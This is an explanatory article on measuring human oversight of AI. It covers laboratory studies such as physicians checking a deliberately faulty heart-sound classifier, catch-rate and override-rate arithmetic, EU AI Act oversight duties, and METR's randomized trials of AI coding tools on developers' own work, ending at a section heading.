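# Measuring human oversight of AI in real work: field trials and deployment data

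## Human oversight of AI and what laboratory studies of it distort

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks an AI system's outputs or actions and can correct, reject or stop them. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked up, a judge who sees a computed risk score before setting bail, and a programmer who approves or refuses the commands of a coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out programming work by itself. Hospitals, courts and companies rely on these people to stop mistakes that testing failed to remove. It is hard to find out how often they succeed, and most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks.

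*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, and then needs the authority, skill and time to act on it. The paper defines oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding way to achieve this is a handover, in which a person takes control once the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the person has to spot a bad output and decide whether to reject it. The most demanding is what the paper calls synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

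Reliance is what people do with an AI system's advice, as distinct from how much they say they trust it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as when a driver steers around a barrier because a navigation app with an old map gives a route down a closed road. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, as when the app correctly proposes a detour around an accident and the driver, sure of knowing better, sits in the queue for forty minutes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. A driver who always obeys a nearly perfect app will usually arrive on time, but this is not appropriate reliance, because the driver will also obey the app when it is wrong.

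An override is a human decision that departs from what the AI recommended or proposed. Two rates measure how well a person chooses when to override. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the person overrides or corrects, and the false override rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the person overrides. Over-reliance lowers the catch rate, and under-reliance raises the false override rate.

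### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

Doubts about laboratory evidence on human oversight are older than today's AI. Researchers studying automated driving put people in simulators, let the automation drive, then made it hand back control and timed how quickly they responded. People in a simulator are in no danger and usually expect something to happen, so it was never clear that their response times would be the same on a real road, an hour into a dull commute.

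In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) describe research on AI oversight as either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of "mostly artificial verification tasks using proxy measures". They found little empirical work on how people oversee AI in real settings.

One of the better laboratory studies is *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). The researchers asked 48 physicians to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The physicians had read that the AI reached 96% accuracy in validation. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the researchers edited the recommendations by hand so that one was wrong in the first block,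 four in the second, five in the third and all ten in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

Half of the physicians saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to commit to their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see the machine's answer. The researchers expected it to help.

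Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong and only two answers were possible, so the physicians also caught 58% of the AI's errors. The cognitive-forcing group, who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, caught 52%, while those who saw the AI first caught 65%. The cognitive-forcing group's unaided answers did not become measurably worse over the session, and in the later blocks they were more accurate than the answers the same physicians gave after seeing the recommendation. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system.

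Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. The physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, so when the two disagreed they may have doubted themselves.

How far we can rely on this evidence depends partly on internal validity, the degree to which a study shows that the thing the researchers varied caused the difference they measured. A confound is something else that could have produced the same difference. Randomization, or assigning people or cases to conditions by chance, guards against confounds because it spreads experience, hearing and temperament roughly evenly across the groups. Schlicker and colleagues randomized who saw the AI first, so that comparison is sound, but it is imprecise because each group had only 24 people.

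The comparison between blocks is weaker. Every physician completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have lowered the later scores. Unaided answers stayed steady, which counts against that explanation, but only one group gave any. The last block also introduced the AI's total failure and the mismatched displays together, and Schlicker and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which mainly produced the result.

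External validity is the extent to which a finding holds for other people, tasks and places. Even a flawless experiment can have very little of it. Eighteen of the 48 participants described as physicians were final-year medical students, and no patient was present.

### How a laboratory changes the result

The most obvious artifact is the number of AI errors. The system had an advertised accuracy of 96%, but half of its recommendations over the whole session were wrong. Experimenters have a practical reason for this, because at a 4% error rate a physician would see only one or two errors in 40 recordings, too few to estimate a catch rate. But people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) documents this effect among people who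 label data. As targets became more common, labelers missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. In one experiment, with targets in 10% of the items, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling several people's judgments did not fix this. Looking for an AI's mistakes is a slightly different task, but it is similar enough to suggest that laboratory studies overstate both the catch rate and the false override rate.

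Participants also know they are being watched. The physicians had given consent, sat in a quiet room and rated their trust in the AI after every fifth recording, eight times in all. Asking them about trust is close to hinting that the AI may be unreliable. People also tend to take more care under observation, so their catch rate was probably higher than it would be in ordinary, unobserved work. This makes it more worrying that so few of them noticed the AI's decline.

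The effect of removing stakes is harder to predict, because it could raise or lower the catch rate. A wrong answer in the experiment harmed no one, and people with nothing to lose may accept the AI's answer without much scrutiny. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely less when a mistake would have consequences for them, such as sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. But overriding the AI is also easier in a laboratory. At work it may mean a second test, a note in the file or an awkward conversation, and Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance.

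Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Seven of the experiments simulated the AI instead of running one. In 20, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and about 45% set tasks outside the participants' expertise. People who lack expertise in a task tend to rely on AI more, especially as the task gets harder, so these experiments probably exaggerate how much professionals would over-rely on it. About half of the 22 papers acknowledge this problem.

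Studies that recruit professionals can also give them unfamiliar tasks. Only one in six participants in the heart-sound experiment had any experience of digital auscultation, which is listening to the heart through electronic recordings. None could examine the patient or check vital signs. A doctor on a ward can do both, and may catch an error that the recording alone would not reveal. But Schlicker and colleagues think that fatigue, competing demands and time pressure probably make oversight harder in practice.

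The order of events in an experiment can also differ from the order at work. In 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments, participants decided first, then saw the AI's advice, then had a chance to revise their decision. Researchers like this procedure because they can compare the two answers to see whether the advice changed anyone's mind. But plenty of workplace software displays its output straight away, and the heart-sound results give some reason to think that the order matters.

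The remaining difficulty is that sessions are short, and most of the reviewed experiments measured a single encounter with a system. Months of nearly faultless service can build more trust than anyone develops over ten recordings. People are also poor at staying attentive through long stretches of passive monitoring, and their skills may fade. These effects would make laboratory catch rates too high as estimates for real work. But someone who has used the same system for a year may have learned where it goes wrong, which would have the opposite effect.

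There is no correction factor for these laboratory results, because some of the artifacts raise the measured catch rate, others lower it, and the size of most of these effects is unknown. The alternative is a field trial, an experiment run on people's real work in its usual setting, such as a 2025 trial in which software developers did their own tasks with and without AI tools. A field trial can keep the randomization and avoid most of the artifacts, but it usually lacks an answer key. A doctor's everyday cases, for example, don't come with the gold-standard diagnoses that the heart recordings had.

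### Two reviewers with the same override rate

When the correct answers aren't known, the easiest thing to count is how often people depart from the AI. The override rate is the share of all AI outputs that the human overrides, and many products record it automatically. A simple calculation shows that a high rate is not reliable evidence of vigilance, nor a low one of rubber-stamping.

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. A share e of all outputs is wrong, and the reviewer overrides a fraction c of those. The remaining share, 1 − e, is correct, and the reviewer overrides a fraction f of that. Adding the two gives

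override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong, so e is 5%. A careful reviewer overrides 30 decisions, all of them errors. A careless reviewer also overrides 30 but picks them at random, so about 5% of them, or one or two, will be errors.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors overridden, of 50 | 30 | 1.5 |
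| Correct outputs overridden, of 950 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Catch rate (c) | 60% | 3% |
| False override rate (f) | 0% | 3% |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong final decisions, if the choice is yes or no | 20 | 77 |

The careful reviewer and the random reviewer look identical on a dashboard. With the careful reviewer, 20 of the original 50 wrong decisions remain. The random reviewer increases the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 77, so the organization would do better with no reviewer.

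An override count gives only the total on the left of the equation, not the three unknowns on the right. If the override rate doubles in a month, the AI may have got worse, the reviewers may have become better at spotting errors, or they may have grown more suspicious of all outputs. To separate these possibilities, an evaluator has to establish which outputs were wrong without relying on the AI or the reviewers.

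Accuracy has a similar weakness. In a yes-or-no task, the final decision is right when the person overrides an error or accepts a correct output, so accuracy equals e·c + (1 − e)·(1 − f). In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, e was 10% and the physicians got 81% right. Agreeing with every recommendation would have given them 90%, so they must have overridden between 10% and about 21% of the AI's correct answers. Their catch rate could have been anything from zero to 100%, because each physician saw only one AI error in the block and catching it would have had little effect on the total.

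Laboratory researchers often report only such totals, even though they know which answers are correct. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which is one minus the override rate. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance, so the false override rate often goes unreported.

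That omission matters most when the AI is accurate. Checking reduces the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions only if reviewers fix more errors (e·c) than they introduce by overriding correct outputs ((1 − e)·f). If the AI errs 5% of the time, the catch rate c must be more than 19 times the false override rate f.

Real reviewers can fall well short of that. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos flagged 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and 10% of the correct outputs. The experts seldom revised their ratings, but suppose a reviewer with the same two rates overrode every output they flagged in a yes-or-no task. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, this reviewer would correct 22 decisions in every 1,000 and spoil 95. They would correct more than they spoiled only if the AI were wrong more than about 19% of the time. Roughly a quarter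 of the judgments in the experiment concerned planted errors, so a reviewer who looked useful there could do harm in real work, where the AI may be wrong less often.

The physicians showed the same pattern, scoring below the AI while it was 90% reliable and above it in every later block. Checking a good AI can still be worthwhile, because some errors do more harm than others. One missed haemorrhage may outweigh a great many unnecessary second looks. But the case for the reviewer then depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and on measured values of c and f.

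### Effective oversight as a legal duty

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, but it sets no metric, threshold or test for this. It does name automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments on the actual overseers. Checklists take few resources, but a reviewer who catches nothing can still pass them. Experiments take many resources and are hard to transfer between settings. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk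 uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

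## The 2025 trial of AI tools on developers' own work

METR, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems, ran a field trial between February and June 2025 in which 16 software developers did their usual work, with AI tools on some tasks and without them on others. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took longer when developers could use AI, although the developers thought AI had made them faster. The researchers set out to measure speed, but the trial also gives a rare view of professionals checking AI output in their own projects, because anyone who works with AI-written code has to decide what to keep.

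### From a list of issues to a coin flip

All the developers contributed to open-source projects, which let anyone read the code and propose changes. Each project keeps its code in a repository and tracks its outstanding work as issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add. The developers had worked on their repositories for an average of five years, and the repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

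Each developer listed issues they wanted to resolve anyway, splitting larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where they could. For every issue, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without. METR then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. In one issue, a function that splits text into sentences treated the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer forecast that the fix would take 45 minutes with AI and an hour without. The issue was assigned to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

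When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant that can search and edit files, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. When METR disallowed AI, they could use a search engine but not generative AI. They usually recorded their screens and noted how many minutes of active work each issue took. They submitted the finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that another contributor usually reviews before it becomes part of the project. The trial's outcome measure was the developer's working time before review plus any time spent on corrections afterward.

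METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Giving AI to eight developers and withholding it from the other eight would have been very imprecise, because programmers differ a great deal in speed and repositories in difficulty. With random assignment by task, each developer works in both conditions, so a fast programmer shortens the average task time in both.

It also matters that the developers defined each task before the coin flip. Earlier field studies of AI coding tools counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. AI can raise all of these without more work getting done, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split their work into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. A researcher who counted lines might have reported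 a large gain in productivity, even though METR found that the same work took longer with AI.

Compliance was good but imperfect. In a sample of screen recordings, developers didn't use AI on about 16% of the issues where it was allowed, and they used it on three of 54 issues where it was not. The trial therefore estimates the effect of being allowed to use AI, which probably differs a little from the effect of using it.

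### Adjusting for the forecast

Some issues took minutes and others took hours, and this variation could easily hide the effect of AI. Becker and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing issues that the developers had expected to take equally long. Let T be the time an issue took, F the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, and A an indicator that equals 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if not. The model is

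log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here α is a constant, δ describes how actual times rise with forecast times, and ε is everything the model leaves out, such as a bug that takes unexpectedly long to fix. β is the difference in log time that access to AI makes among issues with the same forecast. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so β represents a percentage change rather than a number of minutes, which suits tasks that vary so much in length. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The published result corresponds to a β of about 0.17, meaning tasks take about 1.19 times as long.

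Random assignment makes a simple comparison of averages correct over many repetitions of a trial, but in any single trial one group may get harder tasks by chance. This happened in METR's trial, where the developers' forecasts of how long issues would take without AI averaged 116 minutes for the issues assigned to the AI group and 106 minutes for the others. Issues took 34% longer with AI in the raw averages, and 19% longer after adjusting for the forecasts.

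Adjusting for the forecast also removes noise. For issues done without AI, the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.59. If the correlation is similar on the logarithmic scale, the forecast accounts for about a third of the variation in times, and the adjusted comparison is as precise as an unadjusted one with roughly 50% more tasks. A developer who always guessed half the true time would help as much as one who guessed accurately, because the constant α can absorb a consistent error. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its result could not have influenced the forecasts.

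### Nineteen percent slower

The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. METR (2026), an update on METR's developer research, reports that they took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with a slowdown for these developers anywhere from negligible to about twice that estimate. About three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

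Beforehand, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, their estimate implies 80 minutes with it, while the measured effect implies 119. METR also described the trial to 34 outside economists and 54 outside machine learning specialists, who predicted reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

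In an essay on how it presented the results, METR (2025) treats the gap between developers' beliefs and the measured effect as better supported than the slowdown itself. The confidence interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero, so a slightly different sample might have shown no slowdown. But the interval is far from a 20% reduction in task time, and people's optimism about AI seems more likely to hold in other settings than any particular percentage does.

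The measure of belief also has weaknesses. The exit survey asked for one number covering all of a developer's issues, and the exit interviews took place between a day and six weeks after the developer's last issue. The instructions also welcomed participants to the "METR Human Uplift Pilot", which may have suggested that a speedup was the expected answer. But these problems can't explain the whole gap, because developers' forecasts for individual issues were just as optimistic.

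The developers expected AI to speed up their work, but on average it slowed them down. They could still tell fairly well which issues would take longer, and AI did not slow them down on the issues where they had expected it to help most.

This should make us cautious about self-reports of oversight, which are common because they are easy to collect. To judge whether AI saved time, a developer has to estimate how long the same task would have taken without it, but can at least measure how long the task took with AI. To judge their own catch rate, they would have to know how many errors they missed, and overlooking a bug feels the same as reviewing code that has none. The bug may be discovered months later, in someone else's work, or never.

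The trial removes a common reason for believing reviewers' own estimates of how much they catch, which is that experienced professionals know how AI affects their work. It does not prove that reviewers overestimate how much they catch, because nobody in the trial compared perceived and actual catch rates. When staff tell their employer that they check every AI output carefully, they are reporting what they intend to do and perhaps what they remember doing, which may differ from what they actually do.

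People's answers may also be influenced by what they have read about AI. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated on average that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

### How the developers checked AI code

Becker and colleagues measured total time and collected several kinds of evidence about checking. They did not measure a catch rate, and they had no list of the errors in the AI's output from which to calculate one.

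According to usage data for 13 of the 16 developers, they accepted less than 44% of the output that Cursor generated, so they were not rubber-stamping it. But a high rejection rate, like a high override rate, doesn't show that people rejected the right outputs. Developers also reject code for reasons other than error, such as a style that doesn't fit the project.

The developers usually changed the AI-written code they accepted. In an exit survey, all of them reported having to modify AI-written code, 56% said they often needed to make major changes, and 75% said they read every line. These are self-reports from the same people who misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

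The screen recordings are better evidence because they don't depend on memory. METR hired people with programming experience to watch 143 hours of video and label what developers were doing, at a resolution of about ten seconds. After dropping faulty recordings and a few in which developers broke the rules, Becker and colleagues analyzed 84 hours. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and were idle slightly more. Waiting took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9%, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

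That 9% is only a rough measure of how much checking took place. It includes time spent cleaning up code the developer had already decided to keep, and it excludes running tests, which the labelers counted separately even though it is one of the main ways to check AI-written code. METR also labeled shorter recordings first, so the share may differ for longer tasks. Time spent reading is also a poor measure of how many mistakes the developer noticed.

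There is little evidence that checking, or any other single factor, caused the slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible factors and judged five likely to have contributed: developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the repositories, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of information that developers knew but had never written down. They warn that the trial was too small to test the factors individually.

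Over-optimism apparently kept the developers using AI even when it slowed them down, because they thought it was helping. They were free to stop whenever it wasted their time, so in principle having the option to use it should not have made them slower. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before reverting everything and solving it by hand. People can therefore reject most of an AI's individual outputs and still rely too much on the tool, and an employer who looked only at the rejections would mistake this for healthy skepticism.

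Developers who know a task well probably gain less speed from AI but oversee it better. AI slowed the developers in the trial more on kinds of task they knew well, presumably because they had less to gain from help. The same knowledge should make them better at catching errors. One developer described a line that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the AI could not have known about. Someone who knows the line's history will notice if the AI deletes it, but a newcomer may not. If this is typical, the people AI speeds up most could be the least able to check its work, although the trial did not test this.

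After another contributor had reviewed their pull requests, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on further work when AI had been allowed and nine minutes when it hadn't. This is weak evidence that developers missed more errors when they used AI. The difference was not statistically significant, the time included technical work such as resolving conflicts with other people's changes, and the quality of the pull requests looked similar in the two groups. The reviewers could also have missed errors.

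Total time would be an ambiguous measure of oversight even with a very large sample. A developer who merged AI code without reading it would finish sooner, as long as the reviewer didn't send it back, so careful reading would look like lost productivity. A speedup in a trial like this one could come from a better AI, a more skillful user or a reviewer who had stopped checking the code.

### Sixteen people, 246 tasks

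Most criticism of the trial concerns the slowdown. The trial had only 16 developers, but its precision depends more on the number of tasks, 246, because it mainly compares tasks done by the same developer. Results from the same developer may still be correlated, which can make an interval too narrow. Most methods that allow for this gave similar intervals, but one that repeatedly resampled the developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider one. The original interval starts at +2%, so even slight widening could make it include zero. More tasks from these 16 people also wouldn't show how other developers would fare.

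Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to calling the study a randomized controlled trial, since all 16 developers worked under both conditions and there was no separate control group. The tasks done without AI can serve as a control group only if work on one task doesn't affect the time spent on another. Recht doubts this, because developers chose the order of their tasks. They may have become faster with Cursor as they practised, or slower as they tired. If they tended to do the no-AI tasks first, while they were fresh, AI would look worse than it was.

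Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they excluded up to the first eight AI-allowed issues from each developer, which is evidence against a large effect of early learning. No developer reported saving AI-allowed issues for when they were tired, but the researchers could not see everyone's full working day and don't rule it out.

Recht also objects that the model assumes AI changes everyone's speed by the same proportion. This objection is less serious, because random assignment lets us read β as an average even if the effect varies between developers, and four other estimation methods also showed a slowdown. Recht asked METR to publish the data so that others could run their own checks, and METR has since published it. Recht accepts that people overestimate how much AI will speed them up.

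### Practice with the tool

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, though 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued that AI-assisted programming takes much longer to learn than people expect, and that most of the developers in the trial were still learning it. He pointed to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who worked faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR they had forgotten to report more than 100 hours of experience. That developer had been slower with AI, and including them changes the estimate for the experienced group from about 25% faster to roughly no effect.

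Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead researchers, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience with their tools, so inexperience does not explain this trial's different result. Rush added that long experience with AI could make people worse at programming without it. A trial of such people might then show a speedup because their unaided work had become slower.

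*On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a commentary on the trial, calls inexperience by far the strongest counterargument but notes that the developers did not seem to improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. In the discussion below it, someone who had advised METR on the statistics pointed out that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better as Cursor users. Self-ratings are an odd way to defend this particular trial, although METR's staff formed a similar impression from the recordings. A lack of basic skill is unlikely to explain the slowdown. But the trial provides almost no evidence about people with hundreds of hours of practice, who may also have learned which kinds of AI output to distrust.

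### No placebo for a coding tool

Blinding means keeping people unaware of which condition they are in, so that their expectations can't affect the result. Drug trials do this with placebos, but a coding assistant has no convincing placebo. Every developer knew when they could use AI and that METR was studying its effect.

Several developers said that being in the study led them to use AI in unproductive ways. Those who said they were experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, slowed down more than those who used it as they normally would, but Becker and colleagues don't consider the difference clear. Expectations alone probably don't explain the slowdown, since the developers predicted a speedup. The trial can't rule out that some developers treated the no-AI issues as a challenge and worked harder on them.

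The recordings are a bigger concern for evidence about oversight. As in the heart-sound experiment, people who knew they were being observed probably checked more carefully than usual.

A commenter on *On METR's AI Coding RCT* also worried that hourly pay gave developers little reason to hurry, so they could let the AI run. Becker and colleagues considered bonuses for finished issues but feared that developers would split up their work or lower their standards. Developers were paid by the hour both with and without AI, so this would bias the comparison only if AI made it easier to waste time, which it might. Ruby, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, recalls looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, though less during the trial than before it. If people usually work with AI like this, the lost time is part of its real effect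 on them.

### Minutes from the developers' own notes

The trial discredits developers' estimates of how much AI helped, but it relies on their own records of how long they worked. Developers can record the time they spend on an issue as they go, but they can only guess at the effect of AI because they don't do the same issue both with and without it.

Becker and colleagues also checked the notes against the length of the screen recordings. For issues with both, the recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and the notes gave 24%. At the end of the trial, 27 issues were still unreviewed, so the researchers had to fill in the time spent on corrections. They first added an hour to every unreviewed issue in one group and nothing in the other, then did the reverse. Under these two extreme assumptions, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

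### Experts on their own ground

Becker and colleagues concede that their developers were unusual because they were experts working on large, mature projects with strict standards. The researchers say their results are compatible with substantial speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Recruitment may have made the group even more unusual, since people who depend heavily on AI have good reason to avoid a study that takes it away for half of their tasks. One participant said afterwards that they would probably not join another such study for that reason.

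This setting was favorable for oversight because the developers knew the code, cared about its quality and expected a colleague to examine their work. Junior staff asked to approve AI-written changes to unfamiliar software may be less selective than these developers.

### A dated result and a reusable design

The 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of AI's effect on speed. The tools date from early 2025, and METR has since reported that developers are probably faster with newer ones, though it considers its later estimates very weak evidence. Attention has also moved from writing code to reviewing it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity but that code review became a bottleneck. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on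 AI-assisted programming, describes data from 22,000 developers in which review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than individual output.

The design is still worth copying, and with some changes it could measure oversight directly. Researchers could ask professionals to list their tasks in advance, then randomize how the AI's work is checked on each task, for example by requiring a written explanation before approval on some tasks but not others. Independent experts, unaware of which tasks had the requirement, could compare the AI's original output with the final version to see which errors the professionals had removed and which correct parts they had made wrong. That would give a catch rate and a false override rate for each way of checking. Researchers could also ask the professionals what share of the errors they thought they had caught, and compare that with the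 actual share.

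## The follow-up trial and the loss of a comparison group without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the slowdown it had measured earlier that year. As before, it decided at random whether developers could use AI on each task they submitted. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results but described them as unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

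The trial was much larger than the first, with 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The returning developers seem to have gone from a slowdown to a speedup, but the two trials aren't directly comparable because only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and the tools, tasks and pay had all changed.

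### Developers who would not give up AI

During 2025, more and more open-source developers began using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR found it harder to recruit and keep participants, because more developers said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

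METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less compensation for working without AI. It believes that rising expectations of AI did more to deter developers than the pay cut, but bases this on interviews and surveys. Both changed between the trials, so the trial data can't separate their effects.

Agents also made working time harder to record. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, waits an hour while it works, and spends ten minutes checking the result. The developer may do something else during that hour, and could reasonably record 20 minutes or 80, depending on whether the wait counts. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so in those cases the trial was comparing the time taken to produce different work.

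### Withheld tasks and abandoned tasks

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is

(7 × 10% + 3 × 60%) / 10 = 25%

If the developer withholds the three tasks with the largest savings, the trial's estimate will be 10%. The randomization is still sound, and 10% is the right answer for the seven tasks that remain. Adding a thousand developers who all withheld the same kinds of task would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 10%. The trial would also underestimate the savings from AI if the developers who gain most from it declined to join.

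This selection happens before randomization, so it makes the sample unrepresentative but leaves the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it. Dropout after randomization can destroy that comparability. In METR's trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks.

To see the effect of dropout, suppose each group has ten tasks with the same forecast time. Without AI, eight tasks take 90 minutes each and two harder ones take 240, so the average is 120 minutes. AI cuts the time for every task by 20%, so the average with AI is 96 minutes. If developers abandon the two harder tasks in the no-AI group, that group's average falls to 90 minutes, and AI appears to make the work about 7% slower.

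Dropout causes this bias only if the abandoned tasks would have taken longer than the others. Adjusting for developers' forecasts, as METR did in the first trial, helps with tasks that developers expected to be long, but not with tasks that turned out to be harder than expected. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which people who find the tasks hardest leave the control group, but it concludes that this inflates the apparent effect of AI. If AI helps, such dropout should instead shrink the apparent effect, because the people who remain in the control group are more skilled and make working without AI look easier than it is.

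Withheld and abandoned tasks therefore probably both made AI's benefit look smaller than it was, and METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and says the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That wording is strong, given that both intervals include zero.

The lower-bound argument also depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up. They were badly wrong about its average effect in the first trial, but they may still be able to rank tasks by how much AI helps. A blogger's reanalysis of METR's published data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found some evidence that they can. AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This is suggestive at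 best, because TFD gave no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation.

TFD also roughly estimated the size of the bias. If half of the sample is missing, and the missing half resembles the tasks and developers with the largest measured gains, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD acknowledges that no calculation can recover the missing data. If many of the missing tasks are like the one that takes two hours instead of 20 hours, this estimate is too low.

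### Work that people would not have done without AI

Even a trial with no missing tasks would have trouble with task substitution, which happens when people with AI take on work they would not otherwise have done. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document, and the engineer now does four documents and eight pull requests.

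How much more productive is the engineer? The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, as METR assumes in one version of the example, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. In general,

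gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

The first figure is too low because it ignores the benefit of shifting toward work that now takes less time. The last is too high because it counts all the time that work would have taken without AI as time saved, even when the engineer had not thought the work worth doing. METR calls the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. The ordering holds if people divide their time well and have accurate beliefs about what AI speeds up. METR warns that it could reverse if they don't, and its first trial gives a reason to worry about this.

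Task substitution also complicates measures of oversight. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the AI's errors in work they know well and 20% in work they took on only because AI made it possible. If the unfamiliar work grows until it contains half of the errors, the overall catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, although nobody has become less careful. A researcher comparing the two years might blame complacency. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to record whether the person would have done each task without AI.

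### Estimating how long the work would have taken

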